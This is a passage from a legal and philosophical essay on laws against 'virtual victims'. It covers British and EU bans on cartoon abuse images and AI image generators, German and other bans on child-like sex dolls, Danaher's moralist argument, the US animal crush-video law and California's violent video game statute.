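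The police can also take images without prosecuting anyone. In the High Court case *Adamson v Thames Magistrates' Court* (2019), Leo Adamson challenged an order of March 2018 that let the Metropolitan Police keep his images, some of which were drawings. He represented himself and argued only about the drawings. He said the order breached his rights to privacy and free expression under the European Convention on Human Rights. The Court of Appeal had upheld the ban on indecent photographs in *Smethurst*, but Adamson argued that no child had been exploited to make a drawing. He also argued that if the aim was to prevent abuse, the state needed evidence that drawings led to it, and he produced an expert report he had commissioned suggesting that they did not.

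Mrs Justice Cutts refused him permission to bring a full case. She accepted that "in drawings no actual child has been exploited", but thought the ban obviously proportionate because Parliament had defined the images very specifically and set a higher standard than indecency. She set out the government's reasons, including the risks of desensitising viewers and reinforcing dangerous feelings, and how widely the images could circulate on the internet.

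Her point about the definition shows that the law restricts people less than it might have, but not that the restriction does any good. She took the government's reasons from the report by the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which had found them insufficient. Adamson had cited that conclusion to her. She was entitled to disagree with the committee, but she did not explain why in her short judgment. Because the judgment was a refusal of permission, it is also weak evidence that the courts have tested section 62.

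A fuller hearing might still have gone against him. The Convention expressly allows governments to limit privacy and expression for "the protection of morals", and the European Court of Human Rights gives them wide discretion over what that requires. Adamson called morals a subsidiary reason for the ban. Ost thinks a court would probably accept that reason as sufficient, though she thinks it could be argued that the government never properly explained its moral case. A British government could therefore defend section 62 without proving harm to anyone. Justice Kennedy had ruled out that defence for the American government in *Ashcroft*, except where the material was obscene.

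### A better defence than the government's

The consultation paper contained a stronger argument than the ones ministers relied on. Software can make a photograph of real abuse look like a cartoon. The 2008 amendment already covers such an image, but prosecutors have to prove that it came from a photograph, and the software may have removed every trace of that. Antoniou identifies another case that no earlier possession law covered, a freehand drawing of abuse that really happened. In both cases, an image that looks invented may show a real victim. The enforcement rationale usually applies only to realistic images, but here it applies to cartoons too. Johnson's objection that nobody mistakes a cartoon for a photograph does not answer this argument, because the cartoon may have been made from one.

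This defence explains why Parliament might not want to make prosecutors prove that a drawn child is real, but not why the offence also covers images of children everyone agrees are imaginary. McEwen's *Simpsons* parodies would presumably be prohibited images in England, although nobody could think they were based on photographs. As a safeguard, the Act requires the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions before a prosecution can begin in England and Wales. But even if Starmer had refused to prosecute Willott for her scrawl, he could still have been right that she had broken the law.

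Ost and Antoniou both propose keeping the offence as it is but acquitting defendants who prove that the image was entirely invented, which fits this reasoning better. Requiring the defendant to prove this is in tension with the presumption of innocence. Ost defends the requirement by comparing it to the law on carrying knives in public, where the courts have accepted that the person with the knife must show a good reason for having it. She argues that someone who collects images of unknown origin likewise takes the risk that a real child was involved in making them.

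She concedes that a man who downloaded an anonymous image would find it hard to prove where it came from. The defence would mostly help people who could name a published source or who had drawn the picture themselves, and Canada already protects the second group.

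## Bans on software that generates the images

Section 62 criminalises possessing an image, so it does not cover someone who owns an AI model adapted to make such images but has not yet used it. Someone who does use one could delete the images and generate more the next day. According to the British government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, making, possessing and distributing AI-generated abuse images was already a crime, but owning the adapted models was not. Offenders were modifying off-the-shelf models and selling them to one another at a considerable profit.

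In Britain it is an offence to have equipment specially designed for counterfeiting banknotes, even if the owner has never printed one. The justification for such an offence is the harm done by what the tool produces, in this case forged notes that cheat people. The case for banning image generators therefore depends on the dispute about whether the images do harm. If a drawing of an imaginary child endangers real children, a program that makes thousands of such drawings is probably worse, but if the drawing harms nobody, it is hard to see what is wrong with the program.

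### The British offence

The British Parliament passed the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* at the end of April. Section 72 makes it a crime to "make or adapt a thing for use for creating, or facilitating the creation of" child sexual abuse images, or to possess, supply or offer to supply such a thing. A "thing" can be a program, electronic information or a service, so the offence covers people who rent out access to a generator as well as those who sell copies. The maximum sentence is five years. In late August 2026 the official text still listed the section as not in force.

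The crucial words, "for use for", could refer to what the maker wanted the program to do or to anything it can do. On the second reading, a company that released an ordinary image model might commit the offence if users could make abuse images with it. Ministers clearly meant the first, since they wrote in the factsheet that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and is aimed at people who optimise models for this purpose. The factsheet doesn't bind judges, but the wording of the offence supports the ministers' reading, because a general image model, like a camera, isn't made for producing abuse images.

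People who only possess or supply a generator have a defence if they can prove that they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was. Prosecutors don't have to show that an owner meant to use it, whereas another new offence in the same Act, which carries up to ten years in prison, requires them to show that someone ran or moderated an online service with the intention of helping people abuse children.

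The offence also covers programs that generate cartoons in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, where its definition of an abuse image includes the prohibited images of section 62. Someone who possesses a prohibited drawing of an imaginary child faces at most three years in prison, while someone who possesses a program for making such drawings faces up to five, even if he has never run it. A program can make any number of images and its owner can pass it on, which is a good reason to punish suppliers heavily. It is a weaker reason to punish a man who keeps the program to himself, since the worst he can do with it alone is make drawings that Parliament thought deserved at most three years. The Scottish version of the offence avoids this problem because it covers only photographs and pseudo-photographs.

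Parliament also extended an older offence, possessing a manual on how to abuse children, to cover advice on making the images. In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, this includes advice on making prohibited drawings. A text can therefore be illegal because someone might use it to make such a picture. However, Sir Paul Beresford's attempt to ban written fantasies failed.

### Testing a model without breaking the law

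The simplest way to test whether a model will produce abuse images is to ask it for some, but a tester who succeeds has made an illegal image. The Act protects intelligence officers, staff of the communications regulator Ofcom, and anyone who can prove they acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime. According to the factsheet, the Act also lets a minister authorise suitable organisations to possess generators for purposes such as testing what models can do.

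The crime-prevention defence might also cover a careful academic researcher, but he would have to prove it at trial. The generator offence has no defence as broad as the one in section 62, which excuses anyone with a legitimate reason for having an image. Few researchers will want to rely on the crime-prevention defence, so in practice the testing will probably depend on whom the minister approves.

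### The European ban

The European Union has treated generators mainly as unsafe products. Its general law on AI systems, the AI Act, already banned a few practices. A 2026 amending regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added two more bans, which took effect on 2 December 2026. One concerns sexual images of real people made without their consent. The other, according to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's official law database, prohibits marketing, putting into service or using an AI system that generates child sexual abuse material as the 2011 directive defines it.

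Taken literally, that would ban many general image models, so the lawmakers added conditions for providers, the companies that put a system on the market. A provider breaks the rule if generating the material is the system's intended purpose. It also breaks the rule if the system's design makes such output "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and the provider has not built in reasonable and adequate safeguards. The second condition, which has no British counterpart, applies even if the provider never intended its system to make abuse images.

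*The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a reprint of the official reasons for the amendments, gives examples of safeguards, such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering its output. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or make it sufficiently unlikely. This standard will rise as the methods improve, so a system that was lawful at launch may need changes later. Making those changes is fairly easy for a company that runs its model on its own website, but much harder for one that has published the model for anybody to download. Under the recitals, the corrective measures expected of a provider depend on how it released the system.

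| | British offence | EU ban |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of law | Criminal | Product regulation |
| Test | Made or adapted for making the images | Intended purpose, or foreseeable output without adequate safeguards |
| Developers of general models | Not the target | Covered if their safeguards are inadequate |
| Generators of obvious cartoons | Covered, except in Scotland | Probably not covered |
| Maximum penalty | Five years in prison | €35 million or 7% of annual turnover |

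TechCentral.ie's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, which also gives the penalties, reports that national market regulators are the main enforcers of the EU ban. They have little to do with a man generating images at home, because the ban on use applies only to a "deployer" who uses a system for this purpose, and the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. National criminal law still decides whether he has committed a crime, as Deutschlandfunk's *EU-Verbot von KI-Systemen für sexualisierte Deepfakes in Kraft* (2026) notes of sexual deepfakes in general.

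The EU is also revising the 2011 directive, which tells governments what their criminal law must cover. Euronews (2025) reports that the European Parliament voted by 599 to 2, with 62 abstentions, to make it a crime to create, possess or share AI-generated material. Jeroen Lenaers, the Dutch member leading the work, promised that the law would treat it exactly like real abuse material. The European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026) announced that negotiators for the Parliament and the national governments had reached a deal on 22 June 2026. According to The Brussels Times' *EU confronts abuse with AI-focused law updates, extended justice timelines*, the deal would make it a crime across the EU to design or adapt AI systems to produce the material, or to distribute such systems, similar to the British offence. The deal was provisional and still needed formal approval from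 both institutions.

The EU gave different reasons for its two product bans. The ban on sexual images of adults applies only to realistic depictions of identifiable people who have not consented, and the recitals justify it by the lasting harm to those people. The ban on child abuse material does not require an identifiable child. Its stated grounds are human dignity, children's rights and the risk of "normalising, amplifying and perpetuating" sexual violence against children. The dignity ground is close to the minority judges' view in *Sharpe*, while the claim about normalising abuse is a factual prediction that could be wrong. When the lawmakers defend the bans as justified limits on free expression, they rely mostly on the narrow scope of the adult ban, which does not help justify banning material in which no child is identifiable.

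### Judging a program by what it might do

A court applying a law against images can examine what the accused made or kept, but a law against generators can be broken before any image exists, so it needs a different test. Capability alone is not a workable test, because a general model can produce many things its makers never wanted. The British Parliament chose purpose, which prosecutors might prove from how someone altered or advertised a model. The EU added a test of design, based on what the system predictably does and what its maker did to prevent it.

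The purpose test exempts companies that are merely careless, while the design test can penalise companies that meant no harm. The design test also assumes that regulators agree on which outputs are forbidden. They can agree here because the law defined illegal images long before anybody built a generator.

American state legislators have mostly targeted the images themselves, as California did with its 2024 ban on obscene AI-generated material. Tennessee went further in 2025 and made it a felony to possess software specifically designed to create AI-generated abuse material. *Stanley* might not protect such software, since the decision concerned what a man reads or watches at home. But *Ashcroft* protects virtual images that are not obscene, so a state would struggle to justify banning software that makes them. A law limited to software that generates obscene images would be easier to defend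 if the district judge in *Anderegg* was right that producing them is a crime.

### Chatbots

The European ban applies to chatbots that can make pictures as it does to any other image generator. In Britain, UKTN's *New law cracks down on misogynistic abuse online* (2026) reports that the new Act requires chatbots to protect users from illegal content, including child sexual abuse material. After it passed, ministers were considering further legislation on online harms, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws*.

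These laws are harder to apply to a chatbot that plays an abused child in a text-only conversation. It makes no image, so it is not a generator under the British offence, and the EU's definition of the material is also visual. A British prosecutor might try the older law on publishing obscene works, or argue that a particular reply amounted to advice on abuse. The chatbot is a simulated victim in a fuller sense than any drawing, because it responds to what the user does to it. If lawmakers had been concerned with the act of mistreating a simulated child, they would presumably have started with such chatbots, but they started with pictures, which other people can see and police can mistake for evidence of a real crime.

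### Where real children come back in

Justice Kennedy wrote in 2002 that virtual images create no victims by their production. AI tools have since weakened that claim in several ways, some of which would no longer apply if developers trained their models on clean data.

The most direct connection between image generators and real abuse is the training data. In December 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory published an audit of LAION-5B, a public list of links to more than five billion captioned images, parts of which had been used to train Stable Diffusion. They confirmed that more than a thousand of the links led to known abuse images. LAION, the German non-profit behind the list, withdrew it and released a cleaned version the following year.

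How much this matters to the children in those photographs depends on the model. A thousand images in five billion can have had very little effect on what a general model draws, and nobody looking at its output sees any of those children. Amy's case is only partly comparable, because the man who had to pay a share of her losses possessed images of her, and the user of a general model does not. The link to real victims is much stronger for models that offenders adapt themselves. Ministers wrote in the factsheet that some offenders train models on vast quantities of abuse imagery, which means someone collected photographs of real crimes and used them for training.

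This harm happens when somebody gathers the images and trains the model, so it supports a ban on the tool better than a ban on the pictures it later makes. It is perhaps the best argument for a separate offence. But the British offence doesn't depend on it, because prosecutors never have to show what a generator was trained on. Training only on clean data would remove this harm completely, along with the demand for real images that Judge Lee worried about in his *Anderegg* concurrence.

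Training a model on clean data would not protect a child whose face an offender puts into a new image. The morphed image would still have a living victim. According to the factsheet, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds abuse images online and gets them removed, discovered a webpage linking to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims of abuse. The original crime injured those people, and every new picture can injure them again. Filters and refusals might reduce the risk, but only in models whose owners want these safeguards to work.

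The third effect is on investigators and depends only on how real the images look. The charity, usually known as the IWF, describes AI-generated material as increasingly indistinguishable from genuine abuse. According to the factsheet, the number of AI-generated videos it identified rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025. It also recorded a 154 per cent rise in reports of realistic AI imagery, though each report refers to a webpage that may hold one image or many, according to *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), an announcement from DSIT, the British technology ministry. Each realistic fake can take up time that an analyst might have spent finding a real child.

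These figures show a growing workload, but not that police have found any child later as a result. Ministers claimed only that the volume "could affect" the identification of victims. Still, the worry is reasonable, and it applies equally to a model trained entirely on clean data if its pictures are as convincing, but hardly at all to a cartoon generator.

If a realistic generator had clean training data and never reproduced an identifiable child, the remaining arguments for banning it would be the enforcement rationale and the disputed claims about grooming and normalisation. For a cartoon generator that met the same conditions, only the disputed claims would remain. Britain bans possession of either kind if it was made to generate child abuse imagery.

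The 2011 directive allows governments to exempt a person who makes a realistic image of an imaginary child and keeps it solely for private use, as long as no material showing a real child went into making it and there is no risk that it will spread. Its drafters were not thinking of image models, but the condition about source material is the right one to apply to them. Hardly any user could tell whether an image meets it, because the developer chose the training data and, as the LAION audit showed, may not have known what was in it either.

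## Bans on child-like sex dolls and robots

Someone who keeps a child-like sex doll at home is not publishing images or showing them to anyone. Nobody would mistake the doll for a record of a real crime, so the enforcement rationale hardly applies, and making it harmed no child unless the maker copied a real one. The remaining objections concern how the owner uses the doll and how that use affects him. If the character rationale alone can support a criminal law, it should support this one. Legislators have nevertheless defended doll bans mainly as child protection, although the German justice minister admitted that nobody knew what effect the dolls had.

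### Germany's section 184l

Germany's constitutional court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht, upheld the country's ban on child-like sex dolls in *Sexpuppen mit kindlichem Erscheinungsbild* (2026), an order that also recounts the law's history. Section 184l of the Criminal Code came into force on 1 July 2021. It covers any physical replica of a child, or of part of a child's body, that is by its nature intended for sexual acts. Making, advertising or selling one carries up to five years in prison or a fine, and buying or possessing one up to three years or a fine. Using a doll is not itself an offence, but it almost always involves possessing one. The drafters noted that the new offence would cover purely fictional children without restriction, unlike the German offence of possessing abuse images.

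Their two main reasons were that using a doll might awaken or strengthen a wish to do the same to a child, and that the law should signal that nobody may make children the object of sexual acts, "even if only physically replicated". The first is a claim about harm that could be false. The second looks more like a moral judgement, because it doesn't depend on what doll owners go on to do.

In November 2020 the justice minister told parliament that nothing was known about the dolls' effects and that she had therefore put the protection of children first. Six experts addressed the proposal at a committee hearing the next month. Four opposed it, mostly because evidence was lacking, and a fifth was sceptical. The only supporter was a prosecutor, Julia Bussweiler, who said that investigators were increasingly finding dolls in child abuse cases and that in one large case offenders had used them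 to prepare for abuse. The Federal Bar objected that the law would punish "morally contemptible" behaviour without protecting anybody. Parliament passed the law in March 2021, with three opposition parties abstaining. Police recorded 52 cases in 2025.

### Customs law, new offences and an American bill

Germany, Australia and Denmark have passed laws specifically against child-like sex dolls, while Britain and Norway have applied existing laws to them (Loibl et al., 2023, *Exploring different national approaches to prohibiting childlike sex dolls*). The Netherlands added a specific offence in 2025.

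Australia's Parliament created its offence in the *Combatting Child Sexual Exploitation Legislation Amendment Act 2019*. According to Parliament's summary of the bill, the ban covers possessing a doll or other object that resembles a child or part of a child. Senator Marielle Smith said in a speech on the bill that it would also make such dolls "child abuse material" under the Criminal Code and the Customs Act. Australian law therefore puts the doll in the same category as a photograph of abuse, whereas Germany gave it a separate offence. The government presented the bill as protecting children from sexual exploitation. Yet Brown and Shelling's *Exploring the implications of child sex dolls*, written that year for the Australian Institute of Criminology, a government research body, called any escalation from viewing abuse material to abusing children "currently unproven". Brown and Shelling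 thought escalation possible, and also worried that offenders might use dolls for grooming.

BioEdge's *How is the law going to deal with child sex robots?* reports that in 2017 British prosecutors began using the Customs Consolidation Act 1876, which bans the import of obscene articles, and won convictions against several people who had ordered dolls from abroad. Because the offence is importing an obscene article, prosecutors did not have to argue about what the buyer might do next, but the Act does not cover dolls made in Britain.

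In *Child sex dolls and robots*, Chatterjee finds that no single British statute fits these objects well and proposes new offences based on harm. She would restrict dolls that are pure fantasy less severely and exempt those that people make themselves solely for private use. Chief Justice McLachlin made a similar exception for drawings in Canada. German law has no such exception for dolls, so someone who makes one and keeps it private still commits the possession offence.

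The US House of Representatives passed a federal ban on child sex dolls on 13 June 2018. The Congressional Record's *Curbing Realistic Exploitative Electronic Pedophilic Robots Act of 2017* (2018) prints the bill, usually called the CREEPER Act, and the debate. The bill would have added "any child sex doll" to a law against importing and transporting obscene matter, so prosecutors would not have had to prove that a particular doll was obscene. It also included congressional findings that owning the dolls correlates with involvement in child pornography and that the dolls "cause" the rape of minors.

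The debate offered little evidence that dolls reinforce paedophilia. Bob Goodlatte, who managed the bill, said that "absolutely no scientific literature" showed that dolls curb paedophilia, but he cited none for his own view that they reinforce it. The bill's sponsor, Dan Donovan, said science had shown that dolls normalise such behaviour. He named no study, but cited a British figure that 85 per cent of men caught with dolls also had child sexual abuse material. Sheila Jackson Lee, who supported the bill's aim, complained that members had not had time to examine the supposed correlation.

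The bill died in a Senate committee, according to LegiScan's *CREEPER Act of 2017*. Levy argued in *The "CREEPER Act" Would Be Yet Another Unconstitutional Law from Congress* that the courts would have had to strike it down anyway. That probably depends on whether a doll counts as expression. A sculpture does, and Justice O'Connor had wanted statues left outside the 1996 Act. If judges saw the doll simply as a device, *Ashcroft* and *Stanley* would protect its owner much less. Congressmen introduced another version in 2025. According to PolicySoup's *CREEPER Act 2.0* (2025), it would also punish some possession and carry up to five years in prison for a first offence. It had not been enacted when the German judges surveyed the law in 2026, though they listed statutes in several American states, including Florida, Texas and Utah.

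### The German judges disagree

Two men who described themselves as paedophiles challenged section 184l. Both had given up their dolls because of the law. One said his doll had helped keep him from becoming an offender. On 21 May 2026 the judges rejected their complaints by six votes to two.

German constitutional law recognises a core of private life that the state may not intrude on for any reason, and private sexual behaviour normally belongs to it. The majority held that using these dolls does not, because parliament could reasonably assume that it increases the danger to real children, and conduct that endangers others is no longer purely private. In weighing the men's privacy against the safety of children, they accepted that the intrusion was severe and that studies contained signs of both increased and reduced risk. But parliament's assessment only had to be tenable, and they thought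 it was, even if the dolls did not increase the risk from most users.

The majority also accepted a second aim, which was to prevent people from coming to see children as sexual objects and so prevent abuse from seeming normal. They drew on an earlier decision about depictions of violence, which had held that even a wholly fictional scene can violate respect for human dignity if it presents people as objects to be treated at will. This resembles the minority's view in *Sharpe*. The German judges linked it to harm, adding that such depictions can weaken viewers' respect for others and so endanger real people. They upheld the law on both aims "at least in combination", according to the court's English press release, *Unsuccessful constitutional complaints challenging criminal law provisions* (2026).

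The comparison with violent depictions is the weakest part of the order. Unlike a film, which might change its audience's attitudes, a doll in a locked bedroom is seen only by its owner. Justice Offenloch made much the same point in his dissent, saying that the worry about social acceptance concerns public dealings in dolls and hardly applies to their private use. He also found it far-fetched that objects everyone recognises as artificial could endanger a taboo as strong as the one on child abuse.

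Offenloch called section 184l "legislation of morality" without a sufficient rational basis. He wrote that a person who uses a doll must still make a further free decision to assault a child, so the doll makes assault more likely only in the way that evil thoughts do. The majority had relied partly on Bussweiler's testimony and partly on a British figure that 75 per cent of searches prompted by the discovery of a doll also turned up digital abuse material. Offenloch replied that people attracted to children will be overrepresented among both doll owners and offenders, so he would expect an overlap even if the dolls had no effect. The remaining evidence was some television remarks by people who treat paedophiles. One of them, the sexologist Klaus Beier, was worried in principle but had said that he did not see dolls lowering inhibitions in his own few patients.

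On its own, the argument from free decision would also rule out the ban on carrying knives. Offenloch can answer that carrying a knife in the street isn't part of the protected core of private life, but then his case rests mainly on that core and much less on free decision. His criticism of the evidence is harder to answer. The majority's only reply was that parliament need not wait for better studies when children are at stake, which is in effect the Canadian standard of reasoned apprehension.

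Offenloch left open one possible justification, that the state might protect people from being confronted with the dolls against their will. He noted that this offence rationale might justify no more than a ban on advertising, public display and sales to minors.

### Danaher's argument for a ban without harm

The German majority took care not to say that using a doll is wrong whatever its effects. John Danaher, a law lecturer in Galway, was willing to argue it. Danaher (2017), in *Robotic Rape and Robotic Child Sexual Abuse*, discusses robots with a human form, the ability to move and some artificial intelligence. He assumes that the robot lacks moral status, so nobody can wrong it, and he considers only "purely robotic" acts, which make the user neither more nor less likely to do the same to a human being. Those assumptions remove every appeal to harm. The argument then runs:

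1. The criminal law may properly regulate morally wrong conduct even if it has no harmful effects on others.
2. Purely robotic rape and child sexual abuse are wrongs of the kind that the criminal law may regulate.
3. So the criminal law may properly regulate them.

The first premise is legal moralism, which Feinberg argued against in four volumes. Danaher accepts that not every wrong is the law's business. Telling a friend a hurtful lie is wrong, for example, but no reasonable state would prosecute it. He therefore has to show that these acts are among the wrongs that concern the public, and he draws here on recent defenders of moralism such as Antony Duff.

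For the second premise, Danaher relies on research in moral psychology and on claims about the wrongness of virtual acts. Because there is no victim, he says, the argument focuses on the perpetrator's character. For robotic rape, he also appeals to the social meaning of a man acting out the rape of a woman. He thinks the argument is stronger the more humanlike the robot is, and that it fails below some minimum likeness, which may be low. Existing doll laws fit this argument badly. Section 184l covers a motionless replica of part of a body, the kind of object for which his argument is weakest.

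He claims only a prima facie case, which other considerations could outweigh, and writes "regulate" rather than "punish" because a reason for the law to intervene isn't necessarily a reason to punish anyone. He allows that readers may come away doubting the usual reasons for criminalisation. In a 2014 summary on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions, he admitted his own discomfort with the argument's apparently anti-liberal side, writing "I myself balk". He expects evidence about the wider effects to be ambiguous, but suggests that this ambiguity may favour a ban. That makes sense only for someone who already accepts the second premise, because if harm is all that counts, evenly balanced evidence gives no reason to prohibit anything.

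A liberal can ask Danaher where his principle stops. If an act is wrong because of what it displays about the person, a detailed private fantasy may display just as much, and the state would seem entitled to punish that too. Danaher does think that using a physical robot differs in an important way from using a virtual one. Physically acting out an assault does seem worse than imagining it, but it is hard to say why the law should treat the two differently if neither affects later behaviour.

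### Vice without a victim

Some people doubt that being cruel to a robot makes anyone a worse person, since being kind to a robot that feels nothing does not make anyone a better one. The philosopher Robert Sparrow rejects this inference. He holds that abusing a robot can reveal or worsen a vice even if kindness to one earns no credit. In *Robots, rape and representation*, he leaves open whether "raping a robot" is the right description of such abuse.

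One possible explanation for the asymmetry is that kindness aims at somebody's good, and comforting a machine does nobody any good, while enjoying cruelty requires only the idea of a victim. Someone who enjoys a pretended assault on a child takes pleasure in that idea, and it seems reasonable to think worse of him for it.

Sparrow's argument gives good grounds for condemning a man who abuses a child-like sex doll, but rather weaker grounds for imprisoning him. If the abuse only reveals a vice, he had that vice before he bought the doll, and the state is punishing him for a trait and using his conduct as the evidence. If the abuse worsens the vice, the argument for punishing him is the familiar one about corruption, which relies on either paternalism or harm.

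The laws are also poorly suited to punishing vice, because Germany and Australia forbid possessing the doll rather than having sex with it, presumably because police can find a doll but can rarely witness the act. An owner who never uses the doll is therefore as guilty as one who does. A German law article, *The new criminal liability for the possession of sex dolls imitating children*, describes section 184l as a provision that serves chiefly to open investigations. If that is right, the doll matters to the police mainly as a lead to other crimes, and the wrongness of owning it matters little.

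### Dolls as treatment

The same article complains that the law now allows paedophiles nothing but strict abstinence. In 2014 the American roboticist Ronald Arkin had suggested that child-like robots might help some of them, as methadone helps people addicted to heroin. In a 2019 article, *Regulating Child Sex Robots*, Danaher weighed restricting the robots against allowing regulated experiments with them. He concluded that the case for restriction depended on whether the treatment claim could be tested properly. He doubted that it could, and advised great caution. He also noted that therapists consider it best practice to encourage patients not to act on their impulses, whereas a doll would let them do so.

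The German constitutional court summarised the research on doll owners, most of which appeared after the law had passed. In 2022, Craig Harper and Rebecca Lievesley found no evidence that owning a child-like doll raised the risk of abuse, and no specific evidence that it lowered the risk. In 2026 they reported that fictional sexual material, including dolls, might reduce that risk for some users. A German study of people affected by the ban found no sign that dolls had made them more dangerous, but could not conclude that dolls protect children. These studies rely on users' own accounts, and people who want their dolls back have a reason to describe them as harmless. The clinical evidence is no stronger. A coordinator at a German prevention project said that all seven patients she had asked thought a doll would not help them avoid offending.

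A trial would give better evidence, but doll bans make one hard to run. Section 184l exempts people who handle dolls solely as part of their professional duties, which might cover a researcher but presumably not a patient who took a doll home.

If a trial showed that dolls prevented some abuse, someone who cared only about harm would have to support supplying them under supervision. The character rationale would still apply, since supervision would not make the act less depraved, but a consistent moralist would have to weigh that depravity against the children the dolls might have saved. Danaher doesn't say how, because he considers only cases with no effects on others. The German judges came closer to the problem. They accepted that dolls may affect users differently, so the complainant who credited his doll with keeping him from offending might be right about himself. They still upheld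 the ban against him because of the effects dolls might have on other users.

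## Virtual victims in video games and cruelty to animals on film

The bans on images, generators and dolls all concern sex. Killing and torture are common subjects of entertainment, and American legislators who wanted to restrict depictions of them could not use obscenity law, which covers only sexual material. Two of their attempts, one concerning films of real animals suffering and the other concerning violent video games with only simulated victims, reached the Supreme Court little more than a year apart.

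### Films of cruelty to animals

In 1999 Congress made it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to create, sell or possess a depiction of animal cruelty for commercial gain. The law's main target was "crush videos", films of people killing small animals, made for viewers with a particular sexual fetish. Prosecutors also used it against Robert Stevens, who sold films of dogfights, and a judge sentenced him to 37 months in prison. The U.S. Supreme Court held the law unconstitutional by eight votes to one in *United States v. Stevens* (2010).

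The government had asked the Court to treat these films like obscenity, as speech with no constitutional protection, arguing that their harm to society outweighed their value. Chief Justice John Roberts called that test "startling and dangerous". He wrote that the First Amendment already reflects a judgment that the benefits of free speech outweigh its harms, and that Congress may not revise that judgment one subject at a time. He found a long tradition of punishing cruelty itself, beginning with a Massachusetts law of 1641, but no tradition of punishing depictions of it. Every American state forbids the cruelty, so someone who tortures a dog on film can go to prison for the torture, even though the film counts as speech.

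The government's closest precedent was *Ferber*. Roberts described it as a special case, in which the market for the images was "intrinsically related" to the abuse of the children in them. Crush videos seem to fit that description, because somebody kills the animal in order to sell the film. The films also rarely show who did it, so police have trouble finding the makers, the same difficulty Justice White described in 1982. Roberts avoided this comparison, without rejecting it, by pointing out how much else the law covered.

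The law applied to any depiction of someone intentionally wounding or killing a living animal, if the act was illegal in the place where the depiction was made, sold or owned. Hunting is illegal in the District of Columbia, so a shop there could have broken the law by selling a magazine with pictures of a hunt that was legal where it took place. Hunting magazines and videos far outsell crush videos, so most of the material the law covered was protected speech. The Justices left open whether a law limited to crush videos and other depictions of extreme cruelty would be constitutional. Justice Samuel Alito, the only dissenter, thought the law plainly did not cover hunting scenes and predicted that the ruling would revive the trade in crush videos.

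The analogy with children is incomplete because selling a film of cruelty to an animal does the animal no further injury. Amy went on suffering for years because strangers were looking at photographs of her abuse, but an animal has no reputation to lose and cannot know that the film exists. The case for banning the film therefore depends on preventing future cruelty, by removing the profit or by making the culprits easier to catch.

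Congress passed a narrower law in December 2010, the Animal Crush Video Prohibition Act. It covers only obscene depictions of "actual conduct" in which someone seriously injures living mammals, birds, reptiles or amphibians. It punishes making and distributing the films but no longer punishes possessing them. A federal appeals court upheld it in 2014. In 2019 Congress also made the cruelty itself a federal crime when it is linked to interstate commerce or takes place on federal territory.

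An animated film of the same acts is outside this law, however realistic it looks. The seller of a real crush video could presumably claim that it was animated. That defence worried Congress when it banned realistic images of imaginary children, but Congress has not banned realistic animations of cruelty to prevent it. The obscenity requirement also makes the law a poor fit for the animals' interests, because an animal suffers just as much in a film that is not obscene. A film made for people whose enjoyment of animal suffering is not sexual is probably legal to sell, so Stevens could probably sell his dogfight films today.

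### California's conscious "virtual victim"

California's law on violent video games, which Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger signed in October 2005, applied to violence with no real victims. It barred shops from selling or renting certain games to anyone under eighteen, with a civil fine of up to $1,000 for violations. The California Civil Code's *Violent Video Games* (2005) gives two definitions of such a game. Under the first, the player must be able to kill, maim, dismember or sexually assault "an image of a human being", and the game must fail a version of the *Miller* obscenity test rewritten for violence and for minors.

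The second definition covered games that let the player inflict serious injury in an especially "heinous, cruel, or depraved" way, through torture or serious physical abuse. For an act to count as torture, "the virtual victim must be conscious of the abuse" while it happens, and the player must specifically intend to inflict severe pain or suffering "virtually". Serious physical abuse did not require a conscious victim.

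Judge Callahan (2009) explains in *Video Software Dealers Association v. Schwarzenegger*, the federal appeals court's ruling on the law, that the legislators borrowed much of this language from jury instructions in federal death penalty cases. They chose it because it had already survived a complaint that it was too vague. Jurors in a murder trial may need to know whether the victim was awake, because an unconscious person does not suffer. The legislators added the word "virtual" and applied the same idea to characters in games. Read out of context, the law seems to make the consciousness of a simulated being an element of an offence, but its origin suggests a more ordinary explanation.

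The California definition therefore refers to consciousness within the fiction. Hamlet is conscious when he speaks to the ghost, and Polonius isn't once he is dead, although neither has ever had an experience. Jurors applying the definition would have looked at whether the character was awake and reacting, and would not have needed an expert on computers or brains. Likewise, a player who tortures a character normally intends the character to suffer within the story, and would probably be horrified to learn that anything had really suffered.

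Under the distinction, games in which the player makes a character suffer still counted as morally worse than games in which he merely kills.

No court ever applied the definition. The state conceded that this part of the law was unconstitutional because it made no exception for games with some redeeming value to minors, and Callahan's court removed it before striking down the rest. So when the Supreme Court heard the case, only the first definition was left, and it covered only images of human beings. In the Court's transcript of the hearing, *Schwarzenegger v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2010), Justice Sonia Sotomayor asks whether the law would cover a game in which the player maimed and tortured a Vulcan, one of the humanlike aliens of *Star Trek*. The state's lawyer, Zackery Morazzini, says it would not. According to *Judges Say The Funniest Things*, a report of the hearing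 on the gaming site Rock Paper Shotgun, he also agreed that a company could sell the game if its victim were an android.

The abandoned definition had included "characters with substantially human characteristics", so it might well have covered the Vulcan. Both versions depended on how closely the victim resembled a human being, not on whether it could feel, since no character in the games could. According to *Violent Video Games* (Micheli, 2026), the provisions, including the definition of torture, were still in the state's code in May 2026, although a court order prevents anybody from enforcing them.

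### Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association

California's legislators said the law would prevent violent and antisocial behaviour and protect children who play from psychological or neurological harm. By the time of the hearing, the state relied mainly on the second reason. Morazzini told Justice Elena Kagan that he would welcome a fall in violence by young players, but that the primary interest was "the internal intrinsic harm to minors". This paternalist argument is respectable when applied to children, since Mill did not extend his harm principle to them.

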